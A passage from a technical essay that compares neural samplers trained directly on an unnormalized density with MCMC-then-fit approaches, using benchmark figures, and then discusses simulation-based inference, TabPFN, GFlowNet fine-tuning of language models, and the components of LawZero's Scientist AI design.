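In most of these comparisons, however, researchers start with only the density R and have to generate the samples themselves. They train one network directly on R. For the other, they first run MCMC, which uses evaluations of R, and then fit the network to the resulting samples, as in pretraining. The experiments therefore test whether it is better to find the probable regions by training the network on R or by running MCMC.

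### Forty modes, with and without the gradient

For the main experiment in *No Trick, No Treat*, He and colleagues used an equal mixture of 40 round bell curves in two dimensions. One of their samplers, the denoising diffusion sampler (DDS), starts from broad random noise and moves each point towards the target in many small steps. A network determines the steps through

f(x, t) = N₁(x, t) + N₂(t) · ∇ log R(x),

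where t is the time along the path and training adjusts N₁ and N₂. At the start N₁ is close to 0 and N₂ is 1, so the untrained sampler behaves much like Langevin dynamics, the random walk that follows the gradient of the density.

He and colleagues then removed the gradient term and, to compensate, enlarged the remaining network from two layers of 64 units to five layers of 256. They trained both versions with the reverse KL, with trajectory balance, and with a log-variance loss, which resembles trajectory balance but uses a batch average in place of the learned constant Z′. The error below is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the sampler's output and true samples.

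| Loss | MMD with gradient | MMD without | ELBO / EUBO with gradient | ELBO / EUBO without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | 0.074 | 1.497 | −0.45 / 0.49 | −1.93 / 28.52 |
| Log-variance | 0.064 | 1.938 | −0.90 / 0.77 | −2.07 / 16.26 |
| Trajectory balance | 0.054 | 4.413 | −1.73 / 1.36 | −2.62 / 23.00 |

Without the gradient, the samplers lost most of the 40 modes during training, even though their initial samples covered all of them. The starting noise had a standard deviation of 30 in each direction, wide enough to reach every mode, so the samplers didn't have to discover any. He and colleagues found the same loss of modes in a smaller test with three modes, where they trained a normalizing flow on the DDS objective without simulating paths.

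Mode collapse barely lowers the ELBO (the lower bound on log Z). With the reverse KL, the ELBO fell by about 1.5 nats, while the EUBO (the upper bound) rose by 28. A sampler that reproduced six of the 40 modes perfectly and omitted the rest would have an ELBO of −1.90. Because some runs became unstable, He and colleagues used the ELBO to choose which point of each run to report. The ELBO is poorly suited to that choice in a study of mode collapse, but the errors differ by factors of 20 to 80, which seems too much for the choice to explain.

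The plain network's errors don't seem to come simply from a lack of information about the target. He et al. gave it log R(x) as an input, which supplies the value at the current position but not the direction in which that value increases. The errors were as large or larger, between 2.0 and 4.6.

The plain network was able to represent the target. The researchers trained a sampler with the gradient term, then trained a plain network to copy its steps. The copy had an error of 0.121. They then continued training it without the gradient. The error fell to 0.014 with the log-variance loss and 0.015 with trajectory balance, both better than DDS had achieved with the gradient, but rose to 0.333 with the reverse KL. At least two of these losses can therefore refine a sampler that is already close to the target, although training with these losses from a broad start failed to reach it.

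A second sampler, controlled Monte Carlo diffusion (CMCD), depended on the gradient at least as much. Without the gradient, its error with the reverse KL loss rose from 0.075 to 4.011, and the other two losses gave no usable result.

The one exception was a loss borrowed from physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which checks at each point whether the sampler's movement satisfies the equation that governs how probability flows. It reached an error of 0.0034 when training followed the gradient and 0.0040 when it did not. But for this result the intermediate targets were mixtures whose 40 components moved gradually from the centre to their final positions, which someone who has only R doesn't know. With ordinary annealing between the starting distribution and the target, the error was about 7 from a narrow start and 0.2 to 0.3 from a wide one. The loss also requires evaluating the density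 all along the path.

### Sampling first and fitting afterwards

He and colleagues also checked whether MCMC would make better use of the gradient evaluations that these samplers spend on simulated paths.

They chose parallel tempering, which runs several chains at once at different temperatures. The chain at temperature T samples from R^(1/T), so the hot chains see a flattened target and cross easily between modes. From time to time, two neighbouring chains i and j swap positions with probability

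min( 1, [ R(x_j) / R(x_i) ]^(1/T_i − 1/T_j) ).

Suppose the chain at temperature 1 is at outcome C, with a score of 2, and the chain at temperature 2 is at A, with a score of 8. The score ratio is 8/2 = 4 and the exponent is 1/2, which gives √4 = 2, so they always swap. If the positions were reversed, they would swap half the time. When a hot chain reaches a new mode, swaps can carry it down to the coldest chain, which samples from the target itself, and the acceptance rule keeps the proportions right. Unlike ordinary annealing, which passes through the temperatures once, this method keeps all of them in use, so a cold chain stuck in one mode can still receive a point from another.

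He et al. fitted a diffusion model to samples from parallel tempering and compared it with the direct samplers on the 40-mode mixture. Almost all the direct samplers needed several orders of magnitude more density evaluations. He et al. conclude that running MCMC first and then fitting a generative model is still the most efficient and practical approach.

They also question whether the direct samplers are really "data-free". If the network starts out as Langevin dynamics, then early training amounts to running a few steps of MCMC and learning from the approximate samples. On this reading, the training loop generates its own dataset, usually with a less efficient kind of MCMC.

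The loop takes a lot of compute largely because it has to keep replacing its samples. A run with paths of 100 steps, batches of 500 paths and 50,000 updates uses 2.5 billion gradient evaluations. A diffusion model can train on stored samples any number of times without evaluating R again.

### Counting the evaluations

*Progressive Tempering Sampler with Diffusion* (Rissanen, OuYang and colleagues, 2025) gives actual counts for three targets. The first is the two-dimensional mixture of 40 bell curves. The second, Many-Well-32, combines 16 independent two-dimensional systems with two wells each, which makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 modes in 32 dimensions. The third is a 165-dimensional cluster of 55 atoms that attract each other at a distance and repel strongly at close range.

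The table shows the number of density evaluations, with the error in brackets. The error is a Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the sampler's points would have to move to become true samples. A dash means that the method diverged or did much worse than the others.

| Method | 40 modes, d = 2 | Many-Well, d = 32 | 55 atoms, d = 165 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAB | 6.6 × 10⁶ (2.50) | 7.2 × 10⁹ (5.70) | – |
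| DDS | 2.6 × 10⁹ (4.52) | 1.1 × 10⁹ (7.60) | – |
| CMCD | 4.4 × 10⁹ (3.36) | 1.6 × 10⁹ (7.44) | – |
| DiKL | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ (3.23) | 8.0 × 10⁹ (6.59) | – |
| iDEM | 5.0 × 10¹⁰ (3.26) | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ (8.30) | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ (1.95) |
| BNEM | 7.5 × 10⁹ (2.16) | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ (8.41) | 6.4 × 10⁹ (1.76) |
| Parallel tempering, then diffusion model | 1.2 × 10⁶ (3.01) | 8.0 × 10⁶ (5.04) | 1.65 × 10⁵ (1.82) |
| Progressive tempering | 1.0 × 10⁶ (1.93) | 5.3 × 10⁶ (4.99) | 1.5 × 10⁵ (1.81) |

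(DiKL is training with the reverse diffusive KL, and BNEM is a successor to iDEM that learns the energy instead of its gradient.)

In 32 dimensions, parallel tempering followed by a fitted model used about 140 times fewer evaluations than DDS, the direct sampler that used the fewest, and 2,250 times fewer than iDEM. It also had a lower error than any of the direct samplers.

The results on the other two targets are less one-sided. On the 40-mode mixture, FAB did no worse than parallel tempering and used only about five times as many evaluations. FAB is a direct sampler, but it trains a normalizing flow on a buffer of points from annealed importance sampling, which is close to sampling first and then training on the samples. Its advantage disappeared in 32 dimensions, where it needed 900 times as many evaluations as parallel tempering.

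On the 55-atom target, BNEM used about 39,000 times as many evaluations and produced a better sampler. Its energy distribution was much closer to the true one, with a total variation distance of 0.18 against 0.64. This target is also a weak test of how well a method handles separated modes. Rissanen and colleagues note that an ordinary gradient-based MCMC chain mixes on it in 4,000 steps, and that networks struggle with it because of its steep gradients and forbidden regions.

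The counts come from whole training runs. Nobody searched for the smallest run that would have reached a given error, so some of the direct samplers could probably have used fewer evaluations. But cutting their counts by a factor of 140 would take a great deal of tuning.

### Combining tempering and networks

The last row of the table is the method that Rissanen and colleagues propose. They run parallel tempering only at the two highest temperatures and fit a diffusion model at each. To reach a lower temperature T, they extrapolate from the gradients that the two models have learned, s₁ at temperature T₁ and s₂ at the higher temperature T₂:

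s(T) ≈ (1 + w) · s₁ − w · s₂, with w = (T₁ − T)/(T₂ − T₁).

With models at temperatures 2 and 1.5, for example, the estimate for temperature 1 is twice the estimate at 1.5 minus the estimate at 2. The resulting samples are approximate, so the researchers reweight them, refine them with a few steps of parallel tempering, train the next model on them and repeat. Without the extrapolation, the error on Many-Well-32 rose from 4.99 to 24.59.

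The progressive method used about a third fewer evaluations on Many-Well-32, and a tenth fewer on the atoms, than running parallel tempering all the way down. Results were mixed on alanine dipeptide, a 22-atom molecule often used as a test case. With 26 million evaluations each, the progressive method gave true samples a slightly higher likelihood and captured a rare shape better, but the simpler two-stage method reproduced the overall distribution of shapes more accurately. The progressive method also took longer to run than parallel tempering, because it trains a network at every temperature, while evaluating these densities takes very little computation.

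Zhang, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Parallel Tempering via Neural Transports*, put the networks inside parallel tempering instead. In the standard algorithm, two chains can only swap their current points, and the algorithm usually rejects the swap if their distributions barely overlap. Zhang and colleagues train a network to move each point towards the neighbouring distribution before the swap. An acceptance step corrects for the network's errors, so a badly trained network slows the method down but doesn't bias it.

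They measured progress in round trips, which count how many independent points travel from the easiest distribution to the target. In theory, the number of round trips per iteration approaches

1 / (2 + 2Λ)

as the number of chains grows, where Λ measures the difficulty of the whole path. For a 40-mode mixture in 10 dimensions they estimated Λ at 8.3 for ordinary parallel tempering, which allows at most about 5,350 round trips in 100,000 iterations. With 30 chains and five network steps per swap, the best accelerated version made 6,231, more than the ordinary algorithm could make with any number of chains.

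The benefit depends heavily on how many chains ordinary tempering uses. With 6 chains, ordinary tempering made 17 round trips, and the best accelerated version made 34 times as many per density evaluation. The factor was about 3 with 10 chains and 1.7 with 30 chains. With 30 chains, some versions with more network steps did worse than ordinary tempering. On alanine dipeptide, in 66 dimensions, one network step per swap gave 2.3 times as many round trips per evaluation, and five steps gave almost no gain. These figures exclude the computation for training the networks.

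Zhang and colleagues then used the trained networks as direct samplers on a system of four particles. The networks put the wrong share of probability in the modes, but got the proportions right when used inside parallel tempering.

### Is parallel tempering a good baseline?

Other sampling methods can outperform parallel tempering. In *Diffusion Path Samplers via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Young, Cordero-Encinar and colleagues (2026) follow the same path from noise to target as a diffusion model, but without training a network. They estimate the gradient required at each step from a population of weighted candidates, which they update from step to step.

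With the same total number of density evaluations, the new method matched parallel tempering on the 40-mode mixture in two dimensions (a Wasserstein error of 1.14 against 1.13) and did clearly better in 50 dimensions (27 against 42). Parallel tempering was slightly ahead on a ten-dimensional funnel-shaped target. The new method performs its evaluations in about a thousand large batches, while parallel tempering needs two million sequential rounds, so the new method could finish far sooner on a GPU with enough capacity.

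No network learns from the density here, so this result doesn't show an advantage for direct training. A better sampler helps the two-stage approach just as much, because a network can be trained on its output. The result changes how much computation the samples take, and it suggests that the counts for parallel tempering are not the lowest achievable.

Young and colleagues, unusually, also tested real Bayesian posteriors, over the 35 and 61 coefficients of two logistic regressions. They judged the samples by how well they predicted held-out data. The best version of their method had a log-likelihood of −83.7 on the first dataset, against −87.9 for parallel tempering, and −108.2 against −111.0 on the second. These higher scores do not show that its samples are closer to the posterior. The posteriors have a single mode, and four quite different samplers, including parallel tempering, agreed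 to within about 0.2 on both datasets. The new method may well have departed from the posterior in a direction that happens to predict better, especially as the researchers tuned its settings on predictive performance.

It still fails on separated modes. In a five-dimensional test with two modes, Young and colleagues deliberately started all the candidates in the mode with less probability mass. When the modes were far enough apart, every sample ended up in that mode.

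### When the density beats the data

Kanaujia and Arora trained one normalizing flow by maximum likelihood on 10,000 true samples and others using only the density, with FUND, the annealed method that combines forward and reverse KL. They compared the flows on held-out loss, where lower is better.

On the 40-mode mixture, the two were nearly equal, with scores of 7.16 for the flow trained on data and 7.09 for FUND (lower is better). FUND did much better on a 16-dimensional Many-Well target with 256 modes, scoring 13.93 against the flow's 17.14. Its effective sample size on that target was 0.78, compared with 0.001 for the flow. FUND also did better on a 12 × 12 lattice model from physics, which has 144 dimensions, scoring 28.66 against 29.89.

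A density can be more useful for training than a small dataset. With 256 modes, ten thousand samples average about 39 per mode, few enough that a flexible network will start to memorize them.

But the shortage of data was artificial, because an ordinary MCMC method took only 510 seconds to generate 10,000 samples of the lattice model, while the two versions of FUND trained for 36 and 124 hours. In 36 hours, the MCMC method could have produced about 2.5 million samples, though successive ones resemble each other. Kanaujia and Arora did not test how well the flow would have done if trained on that many samples. Once trained, FUND's flow generates 10,000 samples in 2.2 seconds, so the version trained for 36 hours saves time only after about 2.5 million samples.

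FUND's results also depend on the power at which annealing starts, which is hard to choose without already knowing the target's modes. On the 40-mode mixture, a starting power of 0.01 recovered all 40 modes, 0.025 recovered 33, 0.05 recovered 20 and 0.1 recovered 12. The researchers could count the missing modes because they knew the mixture had 40.

### Targets with known local structure

*Delta-AI* (Falet, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports the most favourable result for direct training. The result relies on extra information about R, namely that the score is a product of factors, each involving only a few variables. In a simple model of a magnet, for instance, each atom points up or down and interacts only with its neighbours.

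Take a configuration x and a second one, x′, that differs from it in a single variable. In the ratio R(x)/R(x′), every factor that doesn't contain this variable cancels. If the network generates the variables in a suitable order, most of the terms in q(x)/q(x′) cancel too. The loss is

( log [ R(x)/R(x′) ] − log [ q(x)/q(x′) ] )²,

and Z drops out because it is the same for x and x′. If the loss is zero for every such pair, the network samples exactly from the target. Trajectory balance has to correct every choice in an object with a single score. Here each comparison corrects only a few neighbouring choices, and the trainer can skip generating the rest of the object.

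In tests on models of magnets and similar lattices, training with Delta-AI took less time than 10,000 Gibbs chains (a form of MCMC that redraws one variable at a time) took to mix. Delta-AI also converged faster than trajectory balance. In a model of handwritten digits with 164 hidden binary variables and only 8.9% of the possible connections, it converged faster than Gibbs sampling and the other training methods that Falet and colleagues tried.

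Falet and colleagues measured running time rather than density evaluations, and they didn't include parallel tempering. Tempering would be the natural remedy here, because they chose lattices with sharp peaks, where Gibbs chains get stuck. Still, the result shows that direct training can compete when the trainer can break R into local pieces. They assumed that the structure was known, and they warn that training becomes less efficient when the variables have many connections.

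### From bell curves to theories and text

A posterior over theories would rarely have this local structure. The log-likelihood is a sum over observations, but each term depends on the whole theory, so changing one symbol in an equation can change every prediction. Causal graphs are a partial exception, because common scoring rules add up one term for each variable and its direct causes.

Theories and texts also consist of symbols, so there is no ordinary gradient to build into the network. Most of He and colleagues' samplers did badly without one, which is concerning, though not decisive, because those were diffusion samplers that move points through continuous space. Delta-AI trained successfully on binary variables without a gradient of R. Parallel tempering also works on discrete objects, but only if some theories that score well at a high temperature lead to those that score well at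 a low one. If the score gives no sign that a theory is partly right, the high-temperature chains don't help the low-temperature ones, and parallel tempering fails along with the direct samplers. The ratio between the computation the two methods need on a mixture of bell curves therefore doesn't indicate how much either would need on such a target.

The choice of benchmarks probably also favours MCMC. When a target has no simple formula for drawing reference samples, researchers usually generate them with MCMC. Targets on which every form of MCMC fails can't appear in the tables, although a network that generalizes from the modes it has seen might help most on those targets.

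Nearly all these densities also take very little computation to evaluate. Rissanen and colleagues expect that on harder targets, evaluating the density will take more computation than training the network. Checking a theory against a large body of data would be an extreme case. The number of evaluations would then matter far more than it does for bell curves, and a method that needed even a third fewer could justify a lot of extra training.

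The comparisons of density evaluations each use one fixed target, so they leave out any evaluations saved by amortization. For many similar targets, Rissanen and colleagues suggest running MCMC for each target only at the two highest temperatures and letting a single network apply what it learns across targets as the temperature falls, but they have not yet tested this.

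## Cases in between: simulated pairs and pretrained starting points

The last sections assumed that someone training a sampler on a posterior starts without samples from it. Two common methods get around this, at least in part. A statistician who can simulate data can produce samples from the posteriors of the simulated datasets. A developer can start from a language model, which has learned from human writing what plausible candidates look like.

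### Simulated data come with the right answer

Suppose a statistician draws a hypothesis h from the prior and simulates a dataset D from it. Simulation-based calibration uses such pairs to test a finished sampler, but they can also train one. The probability of a pair is

p(h) · p(D | h) = p(D) · p(h | D).

The right-hand side describes a different procedure, which first draws a dataset D and then draws a hypothesis h from the posterior given D. Both procedures produce any given pair with the same probability, so the h in each simulated pair is an exact sample from the posterior given its D.

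The statistician can now train a network q(h | D), which takes a dataset as input and gives a probability for each hypothesis, by minimizing the average of −log q(h | D) over the pairs. As with language models, this average splits into two parts:

average of −log q(h | D) = average over D of [ KL( p(h | D) ‖ q(h | D) ) + H( p(h | D) ) ].

The entropy H of the posterior doesn't depend on the network, so training minimizes the forward KL, averaged over simulated datasets. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the dataset as the input and the hypothesis as the correct answer. The trainer never computes R or Z.

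For example, suppose four fifths of the coins in a drawer are fair and the rest land heads 90% of the time. Someone takes out a coin, tosses it three times and gets three heads. In 10,000 simulations, about 8,000 coins are fair, and 1,000 of these give three heads. About 2,000 coins are biased, and 1,458 of these give three heads. So 1,458 of the 2,458 simulations with three heads, or 59%, used a biased coin. Bayes' rule gives the same number:

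0.2 · 0.729 / (0.2 · 0.729 + 0.8 · 0.125) = 0.59.

A network that learns to guess the coin from the tosses will also approach 59%, although nobody told it the formula.

Unlike training on an unnormalized density, training on simulated pairs doesn't require computing the likelihood. In a simulation of an epidemic, for instance, the likelihood is a sum over every possible chain of infections, but running the simulation once is easy. Training on pairs does, however, require a prior to draw from and data to simulate. The formula for the energy of a cluster of atoms defines a single target and has neither, so this method can't produce samples from it.

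### Wake-sleep and neural posterior estimation

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used simulated pairs in the wake-sleep algorithm in 1995. The algorithm trains a generative network, which turns hidden causes into data, and a recognition network, which infers the causes from the data. In the sleep phase, the generative network produces simulated pairs of causes and data, and the recognition network learns to recover the causes. In the wake phase, the recognition network infers causes for real data, and the generative network learns to make those causes and data more probable. At first the generative network models the data poorly, so the recognition network trains on simulated data that look nothing like the real data.

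Neural posterior estimation uses only the sleep phase, with a scientist's simulator in place of the generative network. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most common use of the BayesFlow software library for amortized inference. The inference network is usually a normalizing flow or a diffusion model, so it can represent complicated posteriors.

If the likelihood can also be computed, the statistician can check the network's answer for a particular dataset. Kühmichel and colleagues point out that for a perfect network the quantity

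log p(D | h) + log p(h) − log q(h | D)

equals log Z for every hypothesis h, so any variation between hypotheses measures the error. Trajectory balance penalizes the same variation. A statistician could therefore train a network on simulated pairs first and then use R to improve it on the real dataset. But if the hypotheses for this check come from the network itself, it can miss a missing mode, just like the checks described earlier.

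### Networks that only predict

Often people want a prediction and don't need to know the hypothesis behind it. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced prior-data fitted networks for this purpose. The trainer draws a hypothesis from the prior, simulates a dataset, hides one of the outcomes, and trains the network to predict it from the rest. For the coins in the drawer, the network would see three tosses and predict the fourth. After three heads, 1,812 of the 2,458 simulated coins would land heads again, so it would learn to answer 74%. This is the average over both kinds of coin, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

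0.59 · 0.9 + 0.41 · 0.5 = 0.74.

The method is essentially next-word prediction on synthetic data. Müller and colleagues prove that its loss equals the average forward KL from the exact Bayesian prediction to the network's prediction, plus a constant. They tested it on Gaussian processes, a family of random smooth functions whose Bayesian predictions can be computed exactly, and the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the functions had unknown settings, and so no exact formula, the network predicted better than a standard MCMC method and was 1,000 to 8,000 times as fast, not counting training time.

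The best-known network of this kind is TabPFN, which predicts a missing column in a table, such as whether each patient in a list will fall ill. Its developers wrote a program that generates random cause-and-effect systems and draws tables from them. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), pretraining used about 130 million such tables. The first version handled a thousand rows of clean numbers. Prior Labs, the company that now develops the model, describes in *TabPFN-3* (2026) a version that handles up to a million rows and was trained only on synthetic data.

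The September 2026 version, TabPFN-3.5, ranked first on all seven benchmarks in Prior Labs' report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, it scored 130 Elo points more than AutoGluon, which tunes and combines many models, and took a fifth of the time. Elo is a rating based on pairwise comparisons. In a competing team's report, *TabAbax* (2026), TabPFN-3.5 also scored well above its predecessor, with 1,859 points against 1,626.

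These results are good evidence that training on simulations can carry over to real data. But the developers looked at real data when choosing their prior. Benchmarks showed that earlier models of this type did badly at predicting for a group missing from the training rows, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs then changed the program to also generate tables of this kind. Some information about real tables therefore reached the network through its developers, who could test each prior on many real datasets with known answers.

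### When the real data look like no simulation

The training loss averages over simulated datasets, while the statistician cares about one real dataset. Suppose someone tosses a coin from the drawer 100 times and gets only 10 heads. Bayes' rule gives odds of more than 10⁶⁰ to 1 that the coin is fair, because a biased coin would be even less likely to give so few heads. But fewer than one simulation in 10¹⁶ would have 10 heads or fewer, so the network could give any answer for such a dataset without noticeably changing its training loss.

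A person would readily conclude that the drawer contains a third kind of coin. The exact posterior can't represent this either, but at least it has a defined meaning. Kühmichel and colleagues make the same comparison with MCMC. A converged MCMC run returns the posterior of the assumed model, even when that model describes reality badly, whereas a network can deviate from that posterior and give an answer that doesn't correspond to any Bayesian update.

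Researchers call the difference between real and simulated data the simulation gap, and *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that the network's accuracy falls when the real data differ from the simulations. More training on the same simulations doesn't necessarily help, since, as *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) points out, even a network whose training has converged may be inaccurate on real data.

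*Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. It reports how often a classifier could correctly tell a network's posterior samples from reference samples, where 50% is no better than guessing. In one scenario the classifier was right 76% of the time on synthetic data and 85% on real data, and in another 81% and 94%. In two harder scenarios it was right every time on both kinds of data. The real datasets may also have had more difficult posteriors, so the simulation gap may not account for the whole difference.

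Changing the simulations, as Prior Labs did, is the natural remedy, but it doesn't always work. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the rows to be predicted differ systematically from the rows with known answers. In ordinary training, both come from the same simulated process, so the network can fail without warning when they differ. An earlier version of TabPFN, trained on simulated processes that change over time, didn't close the gap on the 14 datasets they tested, and it made results measurably worse on three.

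Even when the prior describes reality well, the network has to generalize. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tosses, so the exact sequence in the real data will almost never occur in training. The network succeeds because it can learn that only the number of heads matters. With more complicated hypotheses, it may be much harder to learn which features of the data matter.

The search problem also returns for hypotheses with a low prior probability. Under a prior that halves with each additional bit, a trillion simulations would include a given 40-bit theory about once and a given 1,000-bit theory practically never. A network might still learn from short theories how to recognize regularities in data, and so infer longer ones. TabPFN shows that this kind of generalization is possible for tables. It is much less clear whether it would work for theories 25 times as long as any particular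 theory the network is likely to have been trained on.

### The two parts of Scientist AI

The 2025 version of Scientist AI consists of a world model, which generates theories, and an inference machine, which answers questions. Bengio and colleagues write that learning the world model depends on observed data, while the inference machine could in principle learn from synthetic data alone. The developers would sample a theory from the world model, simulate statements about the world from it, hide some of them, and train the inference machine to predict the hidden ones from the rest. Prior-data fitted networks are trained the same way, but with a prior in place of the world model.

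Bengio and colleagues compare this to the game of Go. The rules fit on a page, but playing well requires a large network. Since a computer can generate any number of games from the rules, the network doesn't depend on records of human games. They expect the world model to be much simpler than the inference machine too, so the real data only have to be sufficient to identify the best theories.

In Go, however, the rules are known. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have generally been less successful where the world model had to be learned. To learn a world model, a network has to approximate the posterior over theories given the real observations. Pairs simulated from the prior are of limited use because most would look nothing like our world. The developers therefore have to search for theories and score them by prior times likelihood, with all the difficulties described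 in the earlier sections.

If this search misses a theory, the inference machine will miss it too. Suppose two theories each have posterior probability 1/2, and one predicts that an action will cause harm while the other predicts that it won't. The correct probability of harm is 50%. If the world model has found only the harmless theory, every simulation will show no harm, and the inference machine will learn to answer 0%. Its loss on simulated data will be as low as possible, so this stage of training won't reveal the mistake.

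The theories' scores depend in turn on the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the inference machine could estimate the likelihood of the data under each theory, since calculating it exactly would be infeasible at scale. It would then tend to underestimate the likelihood of theories whose predictions are hard to compute. They see this as an advantage, because it would favour a usable theory from chemistry over quantum equations that nobody can solve for a large molecule. But the scores would also change as the inference machine improves, so a theory that scored low early in training might be worth re-evaluating later.

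One proposal for reducing the risk of missing good theories is to give the system all existing human scientific theories as hypotheses. These are useful candidates even though they aren't samples from the posterior, because prior times likelihood can correct the proportions of theories the system already has.

### Sampling with a language model's own scores

Language models are another source of candidates. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, a paper from Bengio's group, turned pretrained language models into posterior samplers. One of their tasks was to fill in a missing sentence in a story. A language model can easily score a complete story, but it writes from left to right, so it can't easily sample a middle that fits a given ending. If X is the beginning, Z the middle and Y the ending, the score of a candidate Z is

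R(Z) = p_LM(X Z Y),

where p_LM is the probability that the language model gives to the whole text. For a given beginning, this is proportional to the prior probability of Z after X times the likelihood of the ending after X and Z.

The sampler starts as a copy of the language model, and training adjusts it with a loss related to trajectory balance. The loss compares scores at every point where the text could have stopped, so the network gets feedback on parts of a sentence as well as the whole sentence. Hu and colleagues took the training texts from the sampler itself, from a flattened version of it that picks unlikely words more often, and from a buffer of earlier texts.

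The task was to fill in the missing fourth sentence of five-sentence stories, with 900 stories for training and 100 for testing. The sampler scored 0.184 on a measure of similarity to the original sentence, compared with 0.094 for supervised fine-tuning on the same stories and 0.081 for prompting. GPT-4, used as a judge, also preferred the sampler's sentences. These measures show that the sentences were better, but not that the sampler produced them in the right proportions.

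Simulated pairs would be another option for this task. If the language model writes complete stories and the trainer hides the fourth sentence of each, the hidden sentence is an exact sample from the model's posterior given the rest. The supervised baseline used stories written by people, so the experiment doesn't show which method would do better with the same compute.

The clearest evidence that the method can match a target comes from a simpler test, in which the model had to produce whole numbers up to 100 with equal probability. The divergence from the target fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that maximizes the score, left the numbers very uneven. But the test required little exploration, because the possible answers were few and known in advance.

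### Arithmetic with 50 worked examples

In another task, GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, had to solve addition and subtraction problems with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. Here X is the question, Y is the answer and Z is the steps in between. Hu and colleagues supplied 1,000 questions with answers and filled the initial buffer with 50 worked solutions. The training problems had three or four numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

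| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

With the same base model, training on R led to much better results than imitating worked solutions, especially on longer problems, though such problems are trivial for current models. This advantage depended on having little data. On a task of classifying sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective, GFlowNet fine-tuning scored 81.1% against 69.1% for supervised fine-tuning with 20 labelled examples, but 87.7% against 89.7% with 50.

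The high accuracy in arithmetic doesn't prove that the network sampled accurately from its target, because the language model's scores were a poor guide to correct reasoning. Hu and colleagues report that PPO found texts with high scores that weren't valid calculator commands. In an example on their slides for a 2024 conference, a string that merely repeats the problem has a log score of −13.17, while the correct calculation has −27.75. A sampler that matched these scores exactly would produce the repeated problem about two million times as often as the correct calculation.

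Hu and colleagues attribute the sampler's success to matching the whole distribution instead of a single mode. In this example, however, matching the scores exactly would hardly ever give the right steps. The 50 worked solutions were probably important to the result because they helped keep the sampler near useful calculations. The paper's main comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the loss.

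The slides list several limitations. The method is slower than supervised fine-tuning, exploration is still difficult, and each trained model handles only one task. It also assumes that the base model is a good model of the world, although language models can be badly calibrated and can make things up. The paper adds that the method improves how a model uses its knowledge but not the knowledge itself.

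### Pretraining supplies proposals

A pretrained model can shorten the search enormously. The earlier 1,000-bit theory, which the prior would produce once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws, might take about 30 tokens to write as text. If a language model that has read related work gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, it writes the whole theory once in 2³⁰ attempts, or about a billion. If the probability is 0.7 per token, it needs about 44,000 attempts on average.

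The trainer can then correct the proportions with weights R/q, where q is the language model's probability for the text. The language model's probabilities don't need to reflect which theories are true, as long as it generates good theories often enough for the trainer to score them with R. In Hu and colleagues' experiments the language model also supplied R, so its mistakes affected the target as well as the proposals. A Scientist AI would need a score that measures how well a theory explains observations.

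A sampler that starts as a copy of a language model also inherits the model's gaps. If the model almost never writes a certain kind of theory, the copy won't either, and fine-tuning the copy on its own output is unlikely to change that. Pretraining therefore helps most with theories that resemble what people have already written. The sampler may find a new theory that combines familiar ideas, but one that needs unfamiliar concepts could have a probability of 1/1,000 at each of ten tokens, and getting those ten tokens right would take about 10³⁰ attempts on average.

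Researchers have also begun to use pretrained networks as starting points for other kinds of inference. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) arranges a scientific simulator's output as a table and uses TabPFN, a network already trained on millions of simulated tables, to help infer the simulator's settings. The approach thus combines simulated pairs with pretraining. How well it works depends partly on how closely the simulator resembles the processes that generated TabPFN's pretraining tables.

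### LawZero's choice of starting point

The idea behind Hu and colleagues' sampler also appears in LawZero's newer design. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe an Explainer, a network that suggests statements that could help answer a question, much as a chain of thought does. The central component, the Predictor, evaluates each statement, and the system averages its predictions over several sets of statements. Hu and colleagues score a text by its probability, whereas the Predictor estimates whether a statement is true, so a fluent but false explanation should count for less.

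The Predictor doesn't start from a pretrained language model. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that their safety guarantees rely on training it on data that distinguish facts from claims. If someone writes that a drug works, the dataset records only that this person made the claim, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the drug works. Ordinary pretraining doesn't make this distinction, and they think it plausibly leads models to imitate human drives. Their safety argument also assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare among the networks from which training could start. That assumption would need a separate justification if training started from a language model.

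They do allow experiments that start a Predictor from a language model and then train it on the new objective. These could provide evidence about the safety and accuracy of the approach before anyone trains a full system. In the intended design, though, the Predictor has to learn language and general knowledge during its own training, so its compute budget has to include that learning.

This design can still use the information in human writing. Records of who said what are real observations, so the Predictor can learn from them much as a language model learns from text. The Explainer must also include a claim's truth as a candidate hypothesis whenever a question involves someone making that claim, so any written claim can supply a hypothesis without a search. But most of these claims aren't labeled as true or false, and the Explainer still has to generate any hypotheses that nobody has stated.

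## Counting the compute of both kinds of training

Developers estimate the compute for pretraining with a simple rule:

C = 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a sum, which makes 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more.

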